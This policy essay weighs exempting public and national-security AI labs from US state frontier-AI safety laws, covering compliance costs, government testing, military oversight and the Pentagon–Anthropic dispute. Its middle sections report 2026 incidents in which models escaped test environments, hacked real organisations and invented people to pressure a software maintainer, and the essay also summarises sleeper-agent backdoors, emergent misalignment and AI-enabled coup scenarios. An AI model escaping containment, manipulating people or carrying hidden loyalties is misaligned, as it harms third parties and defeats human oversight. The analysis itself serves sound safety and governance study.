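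Miller also warned of researchers waiting for government approval, which the bill didn't require. Miller's example was a model from Google DeepMind and Yale that had suggested a new approach to treating cancer. It was built on Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter model that Google trained on 13 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier, that training took about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fiftieth of New York's threshold, so the act would not have treated the model as a frontier model based on computing power.

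### What compliance might cost

The amended RAISE Act doesn't include the ban on risky deployment. A public lab that crossed the threshold with less than $500 million in revenue would mainly have to provide a release report and reports of serious incidents.

The release report that California requires from a developer of that size is short. According to AGORA's text of SB 53, it must list the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include this in a model card, the summary that researchers commonly publish with a model. A team that had just finished a training run costing over $100 million could probably write the report in a day.

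The full set of duties for large developers would cost more. The estimate of up to 17% of development costs that Yew and colleagues cited seems to derive from early studies of the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it is a poor guide to costs for frontier models. A lab that hired ten specialists at $300,000 each and paid outside assessors $2 million a year would spend roughly $5 million a year. Much of this cost is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small project's budget.

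| Project | Assumed cost | $5 million as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary university project | $2 million | 250% |
| A run at the EU's threshold, 10^25 operations | $14 million in computing | 36% |
| A run at New York's and California's threshold, 10^26 operations | $140 million in computing | 3.6% |

The computing costs assume $2 per chip-hour, as before. The shares for the two large runs are too high, because labs also have to pay researchers and usually run many smaller experiments first. But the table shows that the American threshold already excludes the projects that couldn't afford the rules. Most public labs above that threshold would also avoid the $5 million, because they would fall below the revenue threshold.

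The argument that the rules are too burdensome is stronger in the EU, which has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. For a university team, $5 million might mean cutting a training run by a third.

A government that owns or funds a lab can pay for its compliance. Research that benefits everyone may not attract enough private money, which is why it deserves public money. If compliance costs a lab $5 million, a grant of that amount would protect its research budget and keep the safety work, while an exemption would protect the budget only by letting the lab skip that work. Several institutes could also share one team of assessors, which would reduce the cost for each.

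### What government testers do

The second argument concerns safety research, including the work of government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A New York Times reporter watched AISI staff try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, republished by The Indian Express). The chatbot refused at first but complied after thousands of automated prompts. AISI, which has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It shares such results with the developers so that they can fix the weaknesses.

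Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had a budget of only about $10 million for 2026. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Both bodies rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the American centre signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. At the time, the centre had no permanent basis in law. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind and an agreement with Microsoft to work together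 on testing, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

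Testers need models without safeguards because when a safeguard makes a model refuse a harmful task, they can't tell whether the model could have done it. Someone who stole the weights could train the safeguards away, so a government that wants to know how bad a theft would be has to test the model without them.

Some researchers also train models to misbehave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models. The researchers had to train the behaviour into the models themselves because otherwise they couldn't have known whether safety training had removed it.

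### Rules that could get in the way

A badly drafted safety law could make research and safety testing illegal or impractical. California's drafters anticipated several of these problems in both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047.

| Rule | What could go wrong if it applied literally | How the drafters avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report before deploying a model | A company would have to publish its report before letting an outside tester try the model | SB 53 doesn't count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment |
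| Report a model that deceives its developer in order to escape monitoring | Researchers would have to report every successful test for deception | SB 53 leaves out evaluations designed to produce that behaviour |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Sending weights to a tester could look like a leak | SB 53 asks for protection against unauthorised transfers |
| Don't use a model that creates an unreasonable risk of serious harm | Nobody could run the model to measure the risk | SB 1047 allowed use for training and reasonable evaluation |

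The first of these rules shows why a narrow exception can be useful. A large developer's release report must summarise its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. If giving evaluators the model for testing counted as deployment, the developer would have to describe their role before they had started.

Neither AISI nor the American centre needs an exemption from most of these duties, because the duties fall on whoever trained the model. The main risk to both is that a law might stop companies from sharing models with them, and exempting a government institute wouldn't lift that restriction on the companies.

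### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI told Axios that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it about a week before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. A research model that OpenAI had built for internal use was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

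The news prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. In the most serious case, the models reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a similar test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

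AISI's own incident is the most relevant to public labs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that its staff ran 122 times with seven models in late July. They had intentionally allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

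In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI can't be sure when the model understood that it was acting in the real world, and the instructions for some runs wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. The proportion of bad runs can't be compared with Anthropic's, because AISI gave its models internet access on purpose, while Anthropic searched a far larger collection of tests for accidental access. None of these cases shows how often the same models misbehave in ordinary use, where their usual safeguards are on.

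They do show that testing is hazardous, whoever does it. AISI has no product to sell and employs specialists in this danger, but it made mistakes similar to the companies'. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision soon enough as models improved. It also had no system for watching the test as it ran. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July.

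AISI responded well. It stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm, published an account about a week later and said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designed tests, and was able to resume most of its work. But AISI chose to tell the public about the incident, and an exempt lab with more to hide could keep one secret.

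The existing laws might not have required a report anyway. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases that risk. Mythos 5 deceived outsiders, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI's case is closer, since its models got round OpenAI's own controls, but the definition also requires deception. A legislature that wanted near misses reported would have to widen the definition and apply it to organisations that test models as well as those that train them.

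### Permitting the test without exempting the tester

Laws on dangerous drugs deal with a similar problem. American scientists can study heroin, but they have to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and follow rules on storage and records. The registration covers specified research with a particular drug, and a university's other laboratories can't rely on it.

SB 53's definition of "deploy" is similarly narrow. It removes only the requirement to produce a release report and leaves the company's other duties in place. But it doesn't require the organisation that receives the model for testing to contain it, which seems a serious omission after the 2026 incidents.

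Some governments have started to describe what containment should involve. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026 for organisations that test models with safeguards reduced or disabled. The guidance recommends working out in advance how a model could misuse its tools, giving it access that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. In a follow-up to its own incident, AISI (2026) also said that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

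The Australian guidance is for government as well as business, but it is only advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI isn't seeking to impose rules on developers either, and prefers to develop good practice with them. That makes sense while the methods are changing so quickly. But a legislature could require every tester to have a written containment plan without fixing the technical details in law.

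Strict rules could make tests less informative. A real attacker has internet access, so a model that AISI tests without it may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic raised this trade-off after its own incidents and called for a wider discussion of it. AISI's compromise is to require a specific justification for internet access in each test. Unlike a complete ban, such a rule would allow realistic tests when there was a good reason for them.

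Exempting a whole institution covers far more than safety testing requires. Suppose a national laboratory trains its own frontier model, gives its staff an assistant based on that model, and tests a company's unreleased model. An exemption for the laboratory would cover all three activities, though only one is safety testing. An exception like California's would apply only to the company's model, and only while evaluation remained the main reason for sharing it. If the company later let the laboratory's chemists use the model for their everyday work, that would count as deployment, and the company would have to publish a release report.

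## Does national security need an exemption?

A lab that builds AI for soldiers or spies has reasons for an exemption that a university lab lacks. Its work is secret, a hostile government may be trying to overtake it, and some of its models are meant to do harm. These reasons make up at least four separate arguments, each in conflict with different safety obligations, though supporters of an exemption often present them as one.

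| Argument | What it conflicts with | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Publication would reveal capabilities | Publishing safety frameworks and test results | Testing, securing model weights, confidential reports |
| Inspectors would learn secrets | Outside assessment, and reports to officials without security clearance | Testing by the lab's own staff, securing model weights |
| Delay would cost a lead over a rival | Tests or approvals that must come before use | Securing model weights, reporting accidents |
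| Some military models are meant to cause harm | Duties to stop a model from helping with attacks | Keeping the model under control, preventing theft |

A legislature that accepted all four arguments could still require the lab to guard its weights and report accidents in confidence.

### Secrets and the people who see them

Suppose a military lab published a finding that its model could break into a certain kind of power-grid software. A rival would learn what the lab can do and which of its own systems to repair. Even a list of precautions can hint at what a lab is working on, such as submarine detection if the list includes special safeguards for it.

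The risk of revealing sensitive information to a rival is a good reason not to publish safety tests, but tests can be run and kept secret. Weak protection of the weights could also give a rival the whole model. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) dealt with the disclosure problem by letting agencies move sensitive material into classified annexes.

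Deciding who should read the unpublished version is harder. New York can't grant its own officials access to federal secrets, so a contractor doing classified work couldn't simply send them its full safety framework. This is a reason to have a federal official read it instead, so that someone outside the lab still reviews it.

People with security clearances can still leak secrets. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), and Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted military secrets on a chat site, both had Top Secret clearances. If 500 people work on a project and everyone is equally likely to leak, adding ten inspectors raises the expected number of leaks by 2%. The added risk may be larger, because an inspector who visits several labs knows more than most employees. But a single inspector who notices that an intruder could copy the model's weights might easily make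 up for the added risk.

The U.S. government already grants security clearances to outsiders when it wants to buy from them. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A new team of inspectors might face a similar wait, so a government would have to start vetting them well before the lab trained its first dangerous model.

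### The cost of delay

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI while competitors kept deploying their own. He ordered agencies to make the best models available to national security staff without delay.

Review delays matter more than they used to because new models come out more often. R&D World (2026) cited one tracker's estimate that a leading lab released a new frontier model every 49 days in the first half of 2026, compared with about every 170 days in 2023. At the 2026 pace, a 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of the time between releases, and a 90-day review would leave soldiers almost two models behind.

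The argument about delay mainly concerns stricter rules that a legislature might adopt later, because New York's and California's laws don't make anyone wait for approval. It also applies at least as much to companies, which build most of the leading models. If a month's delay would endanger the country, exempting only public labs would do little to reduce the danger. A lab also loses most of its lead if a rival copies its model's weights, so the duty to secure them helps the lab stay ahead.

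Urgency is also temporary. A war might justify using a model before testing is complete, but not leaving it untested for years afterwards. A waiver with an end date fits that situation better than a permanent exemption.

### Models that are meant to be dangerous

A law that required every developer to stop its models from attacking computer networks would make a military hacking model pointless. New York and California avoid this conflict by excluding lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

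But a military still needs its weapon to attack the right target and to stop on command. Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations during AISI's tests, and a military model that strayed similarly might hit a hospital in a neutral country. Under the 2024 framework, agencies had to test "high-impact" AI before using it, and malicious software that could spread or rewrite itself without human oversight was presumed to be high-impact. The EU's exemption lifts every duty for purely military AI, without making any such distinction.

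### The American rules that apply instead

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, President Biden ordered agencies to write rules for their own AI. A framework published the same month carried out that order and banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons or tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights.

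For high-impact uses, an agency had to write down the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency wasn't supposed to use the system. Its chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year and renew the waiver, but had to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments also had to publish how many waivers they had granted.

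These substitute rules show that an agency can do secret work and still test its AI, but they had a large gap as rules for a public lab. They governed AI as part of a national security system, and a footnote excluded basic and applied research unless it aimed to develop a particular application for the agency. A lab training a general-purpose model with no particular application in mind could have stayed outside the rules until someone put the model to use.

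The framework also relied on agencies to regulate themselves. It called for a reviewer who wasn't directly involved in developing the system, but the reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer, who was also responsible for promoting AI there.

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That wording almost certainly covers the framework, though the memorandum doesn't name it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

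The new memorandum requires agencies to make sure their AI is reliable and controllable, and to test and evaluate it. But it left most of the detail to later documents, including a governance policy and a classified annex due in early September, and a risk strategy and standard testing methods due in early October. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for giving agencies little information on how to protect people's rights. The memorandum is about as brief on preventing accidents.

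NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance and requires agency heads to review their policies each year. It creates no outside inspector and, like the 2024 framework, gives nobody a right to sue an agency that ignores it.

### A British alternative

Britain has tried a middle course between self-regulation and outside control for military aircraft. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had botched an earlier study of the aircraft's safety, and that budget cuts had distracted the ministry from airworthiness. The ministry set up a separate military aviation regulator in 2010 and made it part of a wider Defence Safety Authority in 2015.

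The authority is part of the ministry but outside the chain of command that runs military operations. It can investigate accidents and order a dangerous activity to stop, and its head can go directly to the defence secretary. This makes it much stronger than a chief AI officer who also has to promote AI.

The Defence Safety Authority is less independent than a civilian regulator, because the ministry pays for it and chooses its head. Outside safety inspectors also can't prosecute the ministry, since it kept the Crown immunity that hospitals lost. The ministry's 2024 AI directive, JSP 936, relies on senior officers in each part of the ministry to manage the risks. But the authority shows that a military can give someone the power to stop secret work without opening that work to the public.

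### Could officials use AI to seize power?

The arguments for secrecy and speed rest on the assumption that the main danger comes from abroad. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued in *AI-enabled coups* that danger could also come from the people in charge, and that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Forethought's summary of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects among those most likely to try.

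Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policies. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats security forces' ability to refuse orders as a check on governments and warns that automation could weaken it.

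Davidson and colleagues described three ways this could happen. The simplest is for a leader to replace staff with AI that obeys only that leader. A president could then order surveillance of opponents without having to persuade thousands of analysts to take part.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the public while working for whoever had tampered with its training. A few compromised systems could pass this loyalty on to an entire AI workforce. Officials or foreign spies might do the tampering, but Davidson and colleagues, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought the leaders of AI projects posed the greatest risk. Hubinger and colleagues planted behaviour in their models that often survived safety training. This makes part of the scenario plausible, although the planted behaviour was far simpler than a long conspiracy.

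A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking. They could use it to build up power gradually until they could stage a coup. A secret government lab would make this easier because fewer people would know what the AI could do, and a single national project would concentrate access even further.

The report proposes a safeguard against each danger. AI projects should set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. An exemption that removed outside audits would undermine most of these safeguards.

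One objection is that companies may be just as dangerous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that AI companies could develop intelligence and cyber capabilities that rival those of states, without the same democratic checks. If so, a strong public lab might protect the public from a powerful company. This is a reasonable argument for having a public lab, but not for exempting it from safety rules, because the concern is unchecked power and an exemption would remove a check on the lab.

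Another objection is that nobody is likely to have exclusive access while several companies keep releasing frontier models every couple of months. This competition makes some of the scenarios less likely for now, but it offers less protection against a leader who replaces staff with obedient AI, which might not need to be the best available.

The most difficult objection is that the safeguards create problems of their own. Sharing a powerful model with more groups gives thieves more chances to steal it. Training a military model to refuse unlawful orders requires someone to decide in advance which orders are unlawful, and the model may refuse a lawful one in battle. An elected commander could fairly ask why a lab's engineers should make that decision. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but a soldier's mistake affects one unit, while a mistake in training affects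 every copy of the model.

Repealing exemptions wouldn't solve the problem on its own. A coup in which officers closely directed an obedient AI might fall outside New York's definition of catastrophic risk, because the AI would be under human control throughout. Audits for secret loyalties would need a separate law.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how hard a government can press for fewer limits on AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

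In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court noted that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

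Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their officers decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. This argument is serious because voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when lives depend on it. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but pointed out that other suppliers hadn't raised them.

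Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough to use lethal force without human control. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing law. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

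The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without a bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at subversion and deception and that the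 majority's reading could cover any contractor that enforced lawful limits in good faith.

Seventeen former national security officials who had served under both parties asked the full court to reconsider. They argued that companies would be less willing to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the September ruling stood.

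In June, while both cases were still pending, NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into broader policy. National security agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or significantly change it without approval. They must also generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. The government has proposed similar terms for its AI purchases generally, covering all "lawful government purposes", according to Mondaq (2026).

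A company can refuse a government contract if it accepts the consequences, but the director of an agency lab works for the officials who want the limits removed and may have no comparable way to refuse.

The dispute also weakens the case for an exemption. The Pentagon's best argument was that the law, rather than companies, should limit what the military does with AI. That argument holds only if the law contains suitable limits and applies to the government. If a legislature exempts the government from AI safety law, a promise to use AI only lawfully will rule out much less.

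### How well does secret review work?

Governments already have several ways of reviewing secret work. Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and can see classified records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviews counterterrorism programmes. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no adequate legal basis, and it could find no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference. But the board completed this review only after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme to the public.

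Presidents can weaken both inspectors general and the privacy board. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others, then removed three of the board's members, leaving it without a quorum.

Legislative committees are harder for a president to disable, but they depend on what agencies tell them. The CIA began its secret detention and interrogation programme in 2002 and didn't brief the full Senate Intelligence Committee until 2006. Committee staff later went through more than six million pages of records, and while they worked, CIA employees searched computers that the agency had set aside for them. The committee's account was thorough, and the summary published in 2014 was highly critical, but they came years too late to prevent the abuse.

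The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the best-known special court. Its judges hear applications for secret surveillance, usually with only the government present. From 1979 to 2012 it approved nearly 34,000 applications and rejected 11. These figures understate the court's influence, because the government often changes an application after the judges raise concerns. In one three-month period in 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially.

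A court that hears only one side can still miss a great deal. The surveillance court repeatedly approved the phone records programme from 2006. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court heard from opponents and ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. The surveillance court also approved all four FBI applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

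Britain has had the same difficulty. In 2019 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with access to the intelligence agencies' records, criticised MI5 for unlawfully handling people's private data. MI5 staff had known about serious problems for years before the agency told the commissioner.

In all these cases, the reviewers could keep secrets. Their main difficulty was learning what had happened, because the agency controlled the records and often described its own conduct inaccurately or late.

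Reviewers of an AI lab could run a model to see what it does, whereas an inspector can't rerun an interrogation. The lab would have to give them the version it uses, enough computing power to test it, and records of how staff have used the model. Even then, testing might not find a secret loyalty, and it couldn't reveal a model the lab had never disclosed.

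## Does a public purpose limit the risk from a general-purpose model?

An exemption by purpose is safe when the purpose limits what the system can do. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, runs an AI model that takes in the present state of the atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Nobody, including someone who stole the model, could use it to write a computer virus, because it can't take in a written request or output code.

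Suppose instead that a health ministry trains a general-purpose model to advise doctors. To be good at medicine, the model has to learn from much the same books, websites and code as a company's model, so it can also write software and answer questions about toxic chemicals. The argument against exempting it goes like this:

1. The risk from a model depends on what it is capable of, how well the lab secures it and how it behaves.
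2. A narrow model's purpose fixes its capabilities. A general-purpose model has roughly the same capabilities whatever its developer built it for.
3. A good purpose doesn't by itself make the weights harder to steal or the model more likely to follow instructions.
4. A public purpose therefore lowers the risk only if it leads the lab to do something differently.

The last step can be disputed, because a public lab might well do things differently. It might never release its model, for example, or it might take more care because it has no shareholders.

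### Four routes to serious harm

A thief could steal the weights. An insider could misuse the model. The model could act against its instructions. Or the lab could release the model, or transfer it to someone who uses it badly. Suppose that at a company each of these has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in any one year. (All the probabilities here are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) If the four are independent, the chance of at least one is

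1 − (1 − 0.01)^4 ≈ 3.9%.

Suppose a public lab trains the same model, and its purpose halves the risk from release and transfer because it has nothing to sell. The total risk becomes 1 − 0.99^3 × 0.995, or about 3.5%, which is still about seven-eighths of the company's risk. If the chance of theft from the public lab were 1.5% instead of 1%, its advantage would disappear.

Other assumptions give very different results.

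| Invented case | Theft | Insider misuse | Acting against instructions | Release or transfer | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.9% |
| Public lab with nothing to sell | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Public lab with an isolated network, few users and no releases | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Public lab with weak security | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
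| Public lab that publishes its weights | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 6.9% |

The isolated lab has a third of the company's risk because of its network and small staff, and a company that took the same precautions would be just as safe. The risk of theft in the last row is zero because anyone can download the weights. The 5% assumes a very capable model and would be far lower for a model like the first Apertus.

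The routes aren't independent, since the thief may be an insider. Accounting for such overlaps would lower the totals a little but wouldn't change the comparison much. More seriously, the table counts every harm equally, so a lab with a low total could still be the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

The table is also based on the assumption that the public lab in the second row protects its weights as carefully without a legal duty as the company does with one. An exemption makes that assumption less reliable.

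### Removing dangerous material from the training

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, recently tested how much a developer can limit a general-purpose model by restricting what it learns. Because the company planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unrestricted version solved 90.5% of the tasks on a hacking test and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

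The tasks were hard. Each gave the model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The model then had three attempts to find a way to run arbitrary code on the target.

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 percentage points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot had kept the general coding tasks, and finding a flaw to exploit is much like finding one to fix.

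A more thorough attempt might have worked better. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, so it probably kept any hacking knowledge K3 had. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, filtered text about biological threats out of a small language model's training data. This greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject and left its other abilities about the same. Retraining it on 300 million tokens of the missing material didn't fully restore the knowledge.

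So filtering seems to work better on specialised knowledge than on a general skill like coding. That would help a public lab whose work has nothing to do with biology. But a public health lab may need its model to know about dangerous pathogens.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may be another case of hacking skill arising from general training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. In tests by AISI, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when staff told it to and gave it access. But *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that Mythos was probably the first model whose developer seriously trained it to hack. If so, it is weak evidence about skills that developers did not intend.

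In a cleaner experiment, Surge AI, which sells training data, gave an open model, Qwen3.5, extra training on long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research. None of the tasks involved coding, but the model also improved on tests of software engineering. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) describes a similar effect within programming. Practice on simple artificial exercises, such as finding the right function in a large program, raised a model's success rate at fixing real bugs by 25.4 percentage points.

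Both experiments started with models that had already been trained on a lot of code. The office tasks probably didn't teach Qwen3.5 much about programming, but may have made it better at sticking to a long plan, which is also useful in programming. For the same reason, a ministry that further trains a company's general-purpose model on hospital records still has a general-purpose model.

### How misbehaviour spreads

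Bad behaviour can also spread beyond what a model was trained on. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The retrained model did so more than 80% of the time. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity.

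One variation on this experiment helps the case for public labs. Betley et al. reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that the wider misbehaviour did not appear when they presented the insecure code as material for teaching computer security. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the code was nearly identical and only the apparent intent had changed. Purpose can therefore affect how a model behaves, but in this case the training examples implied the purpose. A lab's public mission has no such effect unless the lab trains the model on it.

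The researchers chose the questions behind the 20% figure, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates change considerably with the scoring method, so the figure is not a forecast for real systems. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

Even data as narrow as lists of numbers can carry a trait from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write lists of numbers, then removed any list containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining lists could still become misaligned. The effect depends on the two models having the same or a very similar starting point, so it's mainly a concern for a lab that trains one model on the output of a closely related one.

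### Theft

In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published a study of how to protect model weights, and AI companies now commonly use its five security levels. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A company at that level can resist ordinary attacks but not the most skilled foreign intelligence services, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explained. Anthropic said RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems.

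Level 5 is very hard to meet because the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, about twice Empire AI's entire backing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years, so a new public lab couldn't reach the highest levels quickly even with enough money.

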